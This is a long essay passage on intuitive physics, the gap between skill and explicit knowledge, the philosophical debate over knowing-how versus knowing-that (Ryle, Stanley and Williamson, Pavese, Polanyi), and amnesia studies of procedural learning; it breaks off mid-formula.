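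The accurate model best fitted the catching and releasing of 24 of the 32 students. Of those 24, five drew roughly correct paths and twelve drew straight lines leaving at an angle. Among all 32, only seven drew roughly correct paths, and two of those seven drew all four correctly. None of the 32 drew the path that the impetus theory predicts.

The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 75 per cent comes from fitting models to hundreds of responses from each student, and it means only that accurate physics fit better than four fairly crude alternatives. The 22 per cent comes from three raters who sorted four sketches by eye. But the researchers also put the drawings and the catches on the same scale, by extending each drawn path to find where the bucket should go if the drawing were right. A student's errors in drawing did not reliably predict the same student's errors in catching.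 The average correlation was 0.17, whereas four of a student's catches predicted the fifth with an average correlation of 0.52.

### Would seeing the pendulum move help?

The students had watched a moving pendulum when they caught the ball, but had only a still diagram when they drew its path. Earlier work suggested that this difference could matter. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* that adults were better at picking out the correct path of a ball leaving a curved tube when they saw the event in motion.

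Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which all 67 students drew the ball's path on the screen with a mouse. Half watched the pendulum make a full swing and then move to the point where the cord would be cut. The others saw only that final position.

Seeing the pendulum move changed students' drawings but didn't make them more accurate overall. When the cut came at the bottom of the swing, students who had seen the motion were more likely to realise that the ball would keep its sideways speed, but no more likely to draw the correct curve. When the cut came at the end of the swing, only 6 per cent of them correctly drew the ball dropping straight down, compared with 24 per cent of those who had seen a still picture. Many of the rest thought it would keep moving sideways. So students learned something about the pendulum's speed from watching it, but combined this with the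 same mistaken ideas about physics.

The type of response, then, seems to have mattered more than the picture. Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose a way of thinking according to how precise the answer has to be. A slightly misplaced bucket misses the ball, so it is worth running an internal model of the fall. Someone asked to draw a path may think a rough idea is enough, and reason that because the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down, it must go down and to the right. A straight slanting line fits that reasoning. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but they note that an experimenter could do so by telling people how exact their drawings must be.

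### Could drawing just be a noisier test?

All these results could also be explained without two kinds of knowledge about falling balls. People may use the same accurate internal model for both tasks, but drawing may be a poor way to express what they know. Placing a bucket requires only one point from the imagined path, while drawing the path requires many, and an error in one may carry over into the next. A few badly placed points can easily make a parabola look like a straight line.

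Smith and colleagues discuss this objection, but some of their evidence doesn't rule it out. Very noisy drawings would also produce a weak correlation between drawing and catching. Each student drew each path only once, so we can't tell whether a student who drew a straight line would have drawn it again. If students repeated their errors, noise would be a poor explanation for the weak correlation.

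Other details count against the objection. Noise would scatter the drawings around the right path, but the raters could match 22 of the 32 students' sets of drawings to a recognisable pattern, and 15 of those patterns were wrong. (With eleven patterns to choose from, some of the matches may be luck.) Smith and colleagues rely mainly on what people say. People make the same errors in words as in drawings, even when they haven't drawn anything. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), for instance, found misconceptions about when a ball in flight accelerates and when it moves fastest. An unsteady hand can't cause such mistakes. People might form their general beliefs about motion by misreading the internal model, as the objection would require, but it is more natural to suppose that they reason from separate beliefs.

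So the evidence favours two sources of knowledge, though not overwhelmingly. It doesn't show that one belongs to the body and the other to the mind. Sliding a bucket with a mouse takes little physical skill, and Smith and colleagues mention a proposal that people use yet another system when they physically grasp a moving object.

### Real balls and real hands

In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) used a real ball and a curved tube. One group of students drew the ball's path on paper, another looked at the tube and chose a path from six, and a third reached out to catch the ball. The catchers had to wait until the ball had passed a mark, so that they would move fast and have no time to correct the movement. They did much better than the other two groups.

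This comparison is weaker than the one with the pendulum. The groups were made up of different people, with fewer than 25 in each, and the researchers used different standards, counting a drawing as wrong if it curved at all but a catcher as right if his knuckle came within an inch of the ball's true line. People can also go wrong with real objects. Cooke and Breedin describe an experiment in which 25 per cent of participants pushed a puck through a curved channel as though it would go on curving by itself. However, few people have had much chance to learn from their mistakes at this task.

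The pendulum results show that people can predict a fall fairly well when they have to. The students had to because the computer hid the ball as soon as it left the cord, except in one practice trial per task. The results don't show that fielders predict where a fly ball will land. A fielder can usually watch the ball all the way and may steer by optical acceleration cancellation, which doesn't require predicting the landing point. Smith and colleagues claim only that people's predictions are close to what Newton's equations give, not that anyone solves the equations in their head.

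### Solving the equations without understanding the motion

In physics classes the gap is often reversed, and a student may correctly calculate how high a ball will rise but then give a wrong answer to a simple question about why it comes down. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of whether students use Newton's ideas about force to interpret everyday events. It requires no calculation, and many of the wrong options express beliefs that students commonly hold.

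In a 1982 study, John Clement asked students to draw an arrow for each force on a coin that has been tossed straight up and is halfway to its highest point. If we ignore the air, the only force is gravity, so there should be a single arrow pointing down. The common wrong answer adds an arrow pointing up, which students explained as the force of the throw. *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think* (Robertson, Goodhew and Heron, 2022) reports that up to 75 per cent of students made such drawings after being taught the relevant physics.

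The same students may have no trouble calculating how high the coin rises. If it leaves the hand at 5 metres a second and we round g to 10 metres per second squared, it rises v²/2g, or 1.25 metres. A student can get this by finding a formula that contains the quantities in the question. But the formula is correct only because the coin loses 10 metres a second of upward speed every second, as it does when gravity acts alone. If the throw were still pushing the coin up as hard as gravity pulled it down, the coin would not slow down. The student has used an equation that rules out the upward arrow without noticing that it does.

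Practice with such problems doesn't necessarily cure this. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak studied Korean university students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook physics problems, with an average of about 1,500. In their 2002 paper, they reported that the students could use the formulas and mathematics without much difficulty but still had many of the familiar misunderstandings about force and motion. The students who had solved more problems did not understand the concepts noticeably better. The estimates were rough, and since all the students had done hundreds of problems, the study can't show how much the first hundred had helped. But it does make it unlikely that solving another thousand of the same kind would lead students to answer the coin question correctly.

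Bagnoli and Gronchi (2019), in *Why Is Physics So Difficult?*, note that scores on the Force Concept Inventory rise only modestly over a school or university course, and they suspect that for most students teaching physics is rather useless. That goes too far, because the size of the rise depends a good deal on the course. In 1998 Richard Hake published a comparison of 62 introductory courses with more than 6,000 students. Since a class that starts with a high score has less room to improve, he measured the fraction of the possible improvement that each class achieved:

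gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that goes from 40 to 55 per cent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. Hake found an average gain of 0.23 in 14 traditional courses, which relied mostly on lectures and standard problems. The average was 0.48 in 48 courses where students worked through questions and got immediate feedback by discussing them with each other or a teacher. Teachers supplied their own results and nobody assigned students to courses at random, so some of the difference may be due to keener teachers. Courses built around conceptual questions also give students practice at the kind of question on the test. Still, the large difference suggests that the students in traditional courses could have learned the concepts.

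Donley and Ashcraft had also objected to the claim that ordinary courses do nothing. Many of the studies behind it tested students only once, after a course, so they could not measure improvement. They also thought Clement's question was leading because it told students to draw "one or more arrows" and to make the arrows longer for larger forces, although the correct answer was a single force. Donley and Ashcraft gave drawing problems to separate but similar groups before and after the relevant lectures. They found significant improvements on some problems, though the size of the improvement varied with the problem and the group.

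The misunderstandings may also have become less common, so the old percentages are a poor guide to what physics students believe today. Robertson and colleagues put slightly modified versions of three of the classic questions to students at six American universities who had already studied the topic. They collected 644 answers about the coin, 214 about curved tubes and 429 about the forces on a pendulum. On every question, fewer students gave impetus-like answers than in the original studies. For the pendulum, 63 per cent of the original students had drawn a force in the direction of motion, while 14.5 per cent of the new students drew any horizontal force. All the courses drew on research into how students learn physics, which could explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, and their sample probably included too many wealthy students.

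Even people who know the right answer can get it wrong when rushed. Jennings and Davies describe an experiment by Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty in which physicists and non-physicists drew the path of an object leaving a spiral. When they had to answer as fast as they could, both groups drew curved paths. The physicists evidently still had the mistaken idea after learning the correct one, and needed time to overrule it.

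### Feeling that one understands

Students who can do the calculations have little reason to suspect gaps in their understanding, and people generally overestimate how well they can explain things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip or a flush toilet, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had apparently mistaken their familiarity with the device, and perhaps a rough idea of its parts, for an ability to explain it.

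Their ratings fell much less when the subject was a procedure, such as how to cook something. Most people know roughly whether they can make an omelette, because they have either made one or failed to. They rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they can go on believing that they could. People therefore seem to overestimate their ability to explain things more than their ability to do them.

Writing out an explanation exposes some of these gaps, but a student can also write out something he has memorised. In the essay *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, proposes a harder test: whether you could regenerate an idea if someone deleted it from your mind. He adapted the test from Drew McDermott's criticism of AI programs that seemed to represent happiness only because a programmer had typed the word "happiness" into them. If the programmer replaced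 the word with a random code, nobody could work out what it stood for. Similarly, a person who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so could not recover the belief without asking a physicist again.

The range formula, v² sin(2θ)/g, shows what the test involves. A student who has forgotten it but knows how gravity changes the ball's speed can work it out again, and can also cope when the problem changes. If the ball leaves the top of a 20-metre cliff at 20 metres a second both horizontally and upward, she can use the equation for height to find that it stays up for about 4.8 seconds and lands almost 97 metres away, while a student who has only memorised the formula will answer 80 metres.

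Yudkowsky makes the same point with a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has learned the routine without understanding it won't know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. The test gets stricter as one imagines deleting more knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but he is less sure that he would think of the theorem again if he lost the theorem too.

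People can't delete an idea to see whether it comes back, so they have to guess, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that they will overestimate how much they could regenerate. It is safer to change the problem, as with the cliff, and see whether the person can still solve it. Even then, the test covers only the idea that the person tries to regenerate. A student could derive the range formula from the equations of motion without thinking about the forces on the ball, and then draw an upward arrow on the coin.

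## Is knowing how to do something just knowing facts about it?

Some students solve the equations but misjudge the forces on a coin, and others catch the ball but draw its path wrong. These cases suggest that skill differs from knowledge of facts. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued for this distinction in a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the "intellectualist legend", his name for the idea that a person who acts intelligently first considers some truths about what to do and then acts on them. Philosophers now use "intellectualism" for the broader view that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that, and "anti-intellectualism" for the view that it isn't. If intellectualism is right, a fielder who has never heard of an elevation angle still knows some fact about how to catch, and a physicist who drops the ball either doesn't know that fact or doesn't know it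 in the right way.

A clown who falls over on purpose may make the same movements as a clumsy man who trips, but only the clown shows skill. In *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, Bengson and Moffett ask what makes the difference in such cases, since it can't be anything an onlooker sees. Intellectualists answer that it is a state of mind directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. They think knowing how to do something consists at least partly in having an attitude, such as belief or knowledge, towards a proposition about doing it, and that a person exercises this know-how when the attitude helps cause what she does. This account fits someone who recites "righty tighty, lefty loosey" before turning a bolt well, but it less obviously fits a mechanic who just turns the bolt.

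Ryle named no opponents, and critics have accused him of attacking a view that nobody held. Kremer (2017) defends him in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* by showing that philosophers such as G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing had published very similar views. Kremer also thinks Ryle would have rejected the label "anti-intellectualist", which in his day suggested that instinct and unreason drive what people do. Ryle thought skilled action was intelligent in itself, without any theorising behind it.

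### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument is that if every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of thinking before it, nobody could ever begin. Philosophers disagree about exactly how the argument goes. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rests on three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
2. Whenever a person does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
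3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she has to contemplate that fact.

Ryle rejected the claim that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. Suppose the claim is true, and that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact. A woman tying her shoelaces uses her knowledge of how to tie them, so she has to contemplate a fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she has to use her knowledge of how to contemplate, which requires contemplating another fact, and so on without end. Since people do manage to tie their shoelaces, at least one premise must be false.

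In 1975 Carl Ginet argued that the premise about contemplation is false. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, but she may do so automatically, without putting that fact into words or thinking about it.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, followed Ginet and also restricted the premise that people always use know-how when they act. It holds only for what they do on purpose, since someone who trips by accident isn't using knowledge of how to fall. A driver who brakes at a red light may contemplate the fact that it is red, but she doesn't do so on purpose, so her contemplation needs no know-how and the regress stops. Alva Noë suggested that she might contemplate the fact on purpose but unconsciously. That is possible, but it is hard to see why it should happen every time anyone uses a fact.

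These replies defeat this form of the argument. An anti-intellectualist can restate it without mentioning contemplation, by claiming that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Intellectualists reply that using a fact may be more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using a fact requires further know-how, then using know-how presumably does too, and Ryle's own account would also lead to a regress.

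Brian Weatherson proposed a version of the regress argument in 2017 that is harder to dismiss. Suppose two chess players know that it is good to castle early and to attack before the opponent has castled, but only one regularly follows the maxim that suits the position. Her choice of maxim is intelligent even if she never deliberates about it. If intelligence always comes from know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, she needs to know another fact about which maxim to follow, and then has to apply that fact intelligently too.

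Intellectualists can reply that her good choice is evidence of her know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the regress, but it means that something in the good player picks the right fact without guidance from a further fact, and that seems to be much of what separates her from the other player. Some scholars think Ryle meant only to show that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it first, in which case Ginet agreed with him.

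### Lewis Carroll's student

Ryle adapted another regress from an 1895 piece by Lewis Carroll. Suppose a student accepts that if it has rained, the pitch is wet, and also that it has rained, but doesn't see that the pitch must be wet. His teacher adds the premise that if both of those statements are true, the pitch is wet. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. The teacher could keep adding premises forever, and the student would know more truths without getting any closer to the conclusion. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, not just recite the rule.

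Jason Stanley could reply that the student never understood the premises. On this view, someone who grasps what "if" means is disposed to accept that the pitch is wet, so a student without that disposition doesn't know the facts he claims to know. This reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning, whose critics include Stanley's co-author Timothy Williamson. The student may also just have failed to notice that the rule applied to this case.

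Stanley's reply also brings the two sides closer together. If knowing a fact requires being disposed to do certain things with it, then knowing-that already includes some ability. Robert Stalnaker has defended a similar view of belief, on which to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. A fielder might then believe that a certain way of running works without being able to describe it. This view makes it easier to accept that skill is knowledge of facts, because knowing a fact is then much more practical than being able to state it.

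### Knowing a way to swim

Ryle also argued that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard them. Philosophers call this the insufficiency argument, and it seems to be a bigger problem for intellectualists than the regress argument.

Stanley and Williamson argue, partly from grammar, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about it. When Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper or what to do in an emergency, she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one or what to do. Stanley and Williamson treat "Mary knows how to swim" in the same way. On their analysis, there is some way of swimming, w, such that Mary knows that w is a way for her to swim.

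Critics object that other languages work differently. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for such knowledge, *umet'*, which never introduces a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't "know to play" it. Intellectualists answer that "knows how to play" here means only that John knows how one plays the piano, not how he himself could. This is a fair answer, but it would be surprising if grammar could settle what goes on in a swimmer. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, went further and argued that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, but Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits their paper with starting the contemporary debate.

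The beginner knew from her instructor's remark how she "could swim too", but she still couldn't swim. Her case is a counterexample to the simple version of this view.

Stanley has considered replying that "could" is ambiguous. It may refer to what the beginner can do with her body as it is now, or to what she could do after training. The instructor's remark is true only about what she could do after training, whereas to know how to swim she would need the corresponding fact about the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ephraim Glick has a case that gets round this. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before, and someone tells her that she can swim like that in her present physical state. She now knows the fact that Stanley asks for, but if she fell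 into a pool, she would drown. (Real amnesia can work the other way round, leaving skills in place when memory for facts has gone, but for the argument it is enough that Mary's case is possible.)

A related problem is that telling someone how to do something may not teach them to do it. Mark can pass on his knowledge that Turin is in northern Italy by telling John, but telling John how he could swim doesn't teach him to swim. Intellectualists reply that some knowledge of facts can't be passed on this way either. An eyewitness to a murder can tell a jury who did it, but the jurors still won't know it as she does, from having seen it.

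Ryle also thought that people learn facts more or less at once but acquire skills gradually, and that it makes no sense to speak of partly knowing a fact. However, a person can partly know who came to a party by knowing that some of the guests came, and each piece of that knowledge is a fact. Skill might likewise consist of many facts learned one by one. This weakens Ryle's argument about degrees, but it doesn't explain why the beginner can't swim.

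### Knowing a fact in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson reply to the swimming case that a person can know the same fact in different ways. Someone can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star, perhaps without realising that they are the same planet. Philosophers call these different modes of presentation. On this view, the beginner thinks of the way of swimming only as "that way", the one she sees the other swimmer using. To know how to swim, she must think of it under a practical mode of presentation.

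Many philosophers find the idea of a practical way of thinking obscure. In 2002 John Koethe objected that it may assume what it is supposed to explain. If thinking of swimming in a practical way just means thinking of it as people who know how to swim do, then the intellectualist hasn't explained knowing how to swim. Ryle could accept that swimmers have something beginners lack but deny that it has anything to do with facts. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such ways of thinking doesn't adequately solve the problem.

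To answer Koethe, an intellectualist has to explain what a practical mode of presentation is without mentioning knowledge of how to do the whole task. Carlotta Pavese tried to do this in *Practical Senses* (2015) by comparing practical modes of presentation with the meanings that computer scientists assign to programs.

### A task broken into steps

Two programs can produce the same result by breaking a task into different steps. Suppose the task is to put the names Cara, Abe and Ben in alphabetical order. One program finds the earliest name, moves it to the top and repeats this with the rest, so it places Abe first and then Ben. Another compares neighbouring names and swaps any pair that is out of order, so it swaps Cara with Abe and then Cara with Ben. In *A Theory of Practical Meaning*, Pavese (2017) uses sorting to explain what she means by a method, which is a way of breaking a task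 into smaller operations.

Breaking a task into smaller operations has to stop somewhere, or nobody could ever finish the task. It stops at what Pavese calls elementary operations. An operation is elementary for a system if the system performs it directly, without performing another operation as part of it. Elementary operations differ between systems, because one system may do directly what another has to do in several steps.

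In *Practical Representation*, Pavese illustrates this with four electronic keyboards. On the first, the player produces a sequence of four notes by pressing four keys in turn. The second has a button that plays two of the notes, the third has one that plays three, and the fourth has one that plays the whole sequence. The sound is the same each time, but the instructions for producing it depend on which buttons the keyboard has. People gain new "buttons" through what psychologists call chunking, in which practice joins several movements into a single unit. The operations that are elementary for a person can therefore change over time.

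On this account, people represent a task practically when they represent it through instructions that break it down into operations they can already perform, combined in ways they can already manage. Anyone who represents a task this way can do it. The beginner at the pool doesn't represent swimming this way, because her thought "that is a way to swim" picks out the right movements but doesn't break them down into anything she can do.

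### The same recipe for a cook and a novice

Suppose a cook and a novice both want to make a white sauce and have the same recipe:

1. Make a roux with 50 grams of butter and 50 grams of flour.
2. Add 600 millilitres of warm milk a little at a time, whisking until smooth.
3. Simmer for five minutes, stirring.

Both can read the recipe aloud and learn it by heart, and both know that this is a way to make white sauce. The cook can follow each step as it stands. The novice has never heard of a roux, which is a cooked paste of fat and flour, so he can't begin. He can, however, melt butter, tip flour into a pan and stir. A friend could replace "make a roux" with three other steps:

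1. Melt the butter over a low heat.
2. Tip in the flour.
3. Stir for two minutes.

With the longer recipe, the novice can make the roux, which he couldn't do with the short one. Both recipes describe the same sauce, and the cook would learn nothing from the longer one.

Let E be the set of operations a person can perform directly at a given time, and let C be the set of ways they can combine them, such as doing one after another or repeating one until something happens. A method is executable for that person at that time if every operation it doesn't break down further is in E and it combines those operations only in ways in C. "Make a roux" is in the cook's E but not in the novice's, so the short recipe is executable for the cook but not for the novice, although both can state it equally well.

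A person, then, has the machinery for a task at a given time if he represents the task by a method that is executable for him at that time. He may lack it because he doesn't know how to break the task down into operations he already has, like the novice with the short recipe. A better explanation can fix that. Or he may lack one of the operations. If the novice can't whisk milk into a roux without leaving lumps, his friend can describe the wrist movement in as much detail as she likes, but the description eventually has to end in a movement he can make. If he can't make it yet, he needs practice or a method that avoids the step, such as using a blender. The beginner at the pool may have a different problem. She can already kick, move her arms and breathe, but she can't combine them with the right timing, so what she lacks is in C.

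The recipe is looser than Pavese's theory in one respect. A cook intentionally melts butter as part of making a roux, so making a roux isn't strictly elementary for her, only a step that nobody has to spell out. Pavese applies the strict notion mainly to the motor system, the part of a person that turns intentions into movements. A hand can reach a glass by infinitely many paths and at many speeds, and it can follow each path using different combinations of joint angles and muscle activity. The motor system has to select one of these options, so Pavese argues that its commands must specify a method as well as a goal. A pianist's fingers also move too fast for the feeling of one movement to guide the next, as Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951, so the motor system must prepare whole sequences in advance.

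### Does this answer the smuggling charge?

Pavese's proposal answers part of Koethe's objection. It explains a person's ability to do a whole task by her ability to do the parts, just as we can explain how a program sorts a list by describing simple comparisons and swaps. But the explanation ends in abilities that don't consist in anything further, and Ryle could say that he meant these abilities all along. Pavese also accepts that motor commands are instructions and are neither true nor false. Having an instruction that one can carry out doesn't look much like knowing a fact. Intellectualists reply that the swimmer does know a fact, namely that this is a way for her to swim, and that the instructions are how she thinks of that way. Whether this counts as knowing a fact seems to depend largely on how broadly one uses the word "knowing".

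The intellectualist has a better argument, which is that ability alone isn't enough for know-how either. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him intensely. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, but most people would say that she doesn't know how to. She seems to be missing a fact, namely that the tapping is what annoys him.

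It is less clear whether a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. Ginet thought so, as did Stanley and Williamson. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt he can't do himself. Anti-intellectualists reply that the pianist keeps a general ability that her injury prevents her from using, and that the instructor knows only how the stunt is done, not how to do it himself. Pavese's account also holds that knowing how to do something goes together with being able to do it.

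One can use Pavese's account of the machinery of skill without taking a side in this debate. She argues that every plausible theory of skill, intellectualist or not, needs practical representation.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, focused on what skilled people know but can't explain. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. For example, a person can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but usually can't say how.

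In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi discussed how a cyclist keeps her balance. When she starts to fall to one side, she steers towards that side, so that the bicycle follows a curve and the turn holds her up. At a speed v and an angle of lean θ, the curve needs a radius r of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

A cyclist leaning at 10 degrees stays balanced by turning in a curve with a radius of about 14 metres at 5 metres a second, and about 57 metres at twice that speed, taking g as 10 metres per second squared. Hardly any cyclists know the rule that relates lean, speed and radius. Polanyi argued that learning it wouldn't help them ride, because nobody can work out a radius while falling over and because the rule leaves out other things that matter in practice. He thought rules could improve a skill only if a person already had enough practical knowledge to use them.

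Polanyi also distinguished what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. Someone hammering a nail watches the nail and relies on the feel of the handle in her palm. If a pianist starts attending to her fingers instead of the music, she may have to stop playing. This suggests that skilled people explain their skills badly partly because explaining requires them to attend to something they normally only rely on.

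None of this refutes intellectualism, because a person may know a fact without being able to put it into words. But the term "tacit knowledge" can suggest that the cyclist knows the formula for the radius and merely can't say it. Crease objects to this idea, arguing that athletes and physicists know about different things. People who credit athletes with hidden knowledge of physics mean it as a compliment, but he thinks they assume that real knowledge must be theoretical. He prefers the French distinction between *connaître*, which he explains as concrete, practical knowledge, and *savoir*, which he uses for theoretical knowledge.

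Crease's example is an experiment by Michael McBeath, one of the psychologists behind the linear optical trajectory account of catching. McBeath and his collaborators asked people whether a ball would roll faster down a short path with a constant slope or a longer one with two steep slopes and a flat stretch in between. Most people chose the short path, but skateboarders were more likely to choose the long one, which is faster.

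The long path can be faster because the ball picks up speed early. Suppose an object slides without friction down a drop of 2 metres over a horizontal distance of 4 metres. A straight slope takes it 1.41 seconds. If it goes down a 45-degree slope for the first metre of the drop, along 2 metres of flat and then down another 45-degree slope, it takes 1.34 seconds, although the path is longer. (A rolling ball takes more time on both paths, in the same proportion.)

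An article about the experiment credited skateboarders with knowing physics. Crease thinks the result only illustrates how counterintuitive physics can be, and he doubts that anyone would learn much from putting physicists on skateboards. But the example is awkward for him because the skateboarders answered a question about a ball on a ramp, as a physicist might, and did better than other people without riding anything. If riding taught them the answer, then practical knowledge of one's own body can sometimes become knowledge about other objects. Still, the skateboarders may know only that steep starts are fast, which is much less than knowing the laws of motion.

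The pendulum experiment fits Crease's view better in some ways, because errors in catching the ball hardly predicted errors in drawing its path. But both tasks concerned the path of the same ball, so the students seem to have had two kinds of knowledge about one thing. Crease is probably right that an athlete's knowledge isn't the physicist's knowledge in hidden form, but wrong to treat the two subjects as entirely separate.

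An intellectualist could accept most of what Crease says. "This is a way for me to swim" is a statement about what the speaker's body can do, and no mechanics textbook contains it. His argument therefore counts against the claim that the cyclist knows the formula without realizing it, but not against the claim that she knows some fact about how to ride.

Ryle and the intellectualists agree that someone can state a method without being able to carry it out, as when a novice recites a recipe perfectly but can't make the sauce. Ryle thought this was because skill isn't a matter of having information. Intellectualists think a person can know and repeat the right information without grasping it in the practical way that swimming or cooking requires.

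## Why does it take practice to turn instructions into skill?

A novice cook who can recite a recipe but can't follow it needs practice, although philosophers disagree about what to call the thing he lacks. One explanation for why he needs practice is that the brain stores facts and skills separately, so learning the instructions doesn't give him the skill to carry them out. The best-known evidence for this comes from a man with amnesia.

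In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old patient, known as H.M., to control his epileptic seizures. Afterwards H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened, although his intelligence and perception seemed unharmed. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. This is hard at first, because a pencil moving away from the body appears to come towards it. H.M. learned to do it over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he did not remember ever doing the task (Squire, 2009, *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*).

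Other patients show the same pattern. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) found that people with Alzheimer's disease or amnesia learned to trace in a mirror as well as healthy people did, and could transfer the skill to a new pattern. H.M. still had the skill after a year. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target, and all of them learned it normally. Even within one task, one kind of learning can happen without the other. When H.M. practised finding his way through a maze by touch, he got faster but kept making as many wrong turns as before.

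These were all tests of movement, so for a time researchers thought motor skill might be an exception. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire asked amnesic patients to read groups of words in mirror writing. The patients got faster at the same rate as healthy people and kept the skill for at least three months, though they remembered little about the words or the sessions. Cohen and Squire therefore drew a general distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they appealed explicitly to Ryle's distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how.

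Tracing a star and recalling a session probably depend on different kinds of memory. If tracing simply demanded less of the same memory, we wouldn't expect to find patients with the opposite problem. But in 1988 William Heindel, Nelson Butters and David Salmon reported that people with Huntington's disease, which damages a different part of the brain, learned rotor pursuit poorly even though they did better than amnesic patients on tests of memory for words. The separation isn't complete, however. H.M. could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after his operation, presumably because he had walked through its rooms thousands of times.

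### What H.M. did and did not learn

Stanley and Krakauer argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) that neuroscientists have drawn the wrong lesson from H.M. Each time he did the task, someone first told him what to do, and he used that information before forgetting it. Stanley and Krakauer also describe an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess from their shape. The patients became better at handling the tools over several days, but only because someone explained the tools to them again every day. Since they needed that daily explanation, they would hardly count as skilled.

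On this view, a skilled person uses knowledge of facts to choose the right action, and practice then makes that action smoother and more consistent. Stanley and Krakauer call these qualities motor acuity and don't count them as knowledge. They compare acuity to the sharper perception people develop when they practise judging the angles of lines. H.M. could improve his acuity but could not accumulate knowledge about what to do. A healthy person practising with Roy and Park's tools might notice that a certain posture helps, adopt it, and outperform the patients.

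This is a good reason not to equate skill with what H.M. kept, but it doesn't explain why he improved. He presumably heard much the same instructions on the third day as on the first, so they can't be why he traced better on the third. Stanley and Krakauer also hold that people can know facts without being able to put them into words. If so, H.M. may have learned facts even though he couldn't describe what he had learned. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object instead that an argument meant to show how skill depends on knowledge starts by treating them as two separate kinds of thing.

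A later case gives Stanley and Krakauer some support. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes Emma Gregory and colleagues' study of L.S.J., who had been skilled at art, music, flying and driving before her amnesia. She had lost much of her factual knowledge, including who had painted famous works of art, but she kept factual knowledge related to her own skills. If the brain kept facts and skills strictly separate, it would be hard to explain why damage to her memory for facts spared the ones related to her skills.

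### Is the learning unconscious?

H.M. couldn't say afterwards what he had learned, but he may have been aware of it while he was learning. In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) left out amnesic patients because researchers had hardly studied whether these patients are aware of what they are learning at the time. They reviewed experiments on healthy people instead, and concluded that none had satisfactorily shown that people learn things without being aware of them.

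One of their objections is that experimenters often ask about the wrong thing. In a typical study, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They can then judge whether new strings follow the rules with better than chance accuracy, but they can't state the rules. A person may have learned only that many of the strings began with the same two letters, which would be enough to sort quite a few new ones correctly. Her failure to state the rules would then not be a sign of unconscious knowledge, because she had never learned them, and she might well be able to report the two letters if asked.

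Shanks and St. John found one experiment more troubling for their view. In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person on a computer friendlier. The participant chose one of 12 attitudes, numbered from very unfriendly to loving, and the computer responded with an attitude of its own:

response = attitude entered − 2 + r

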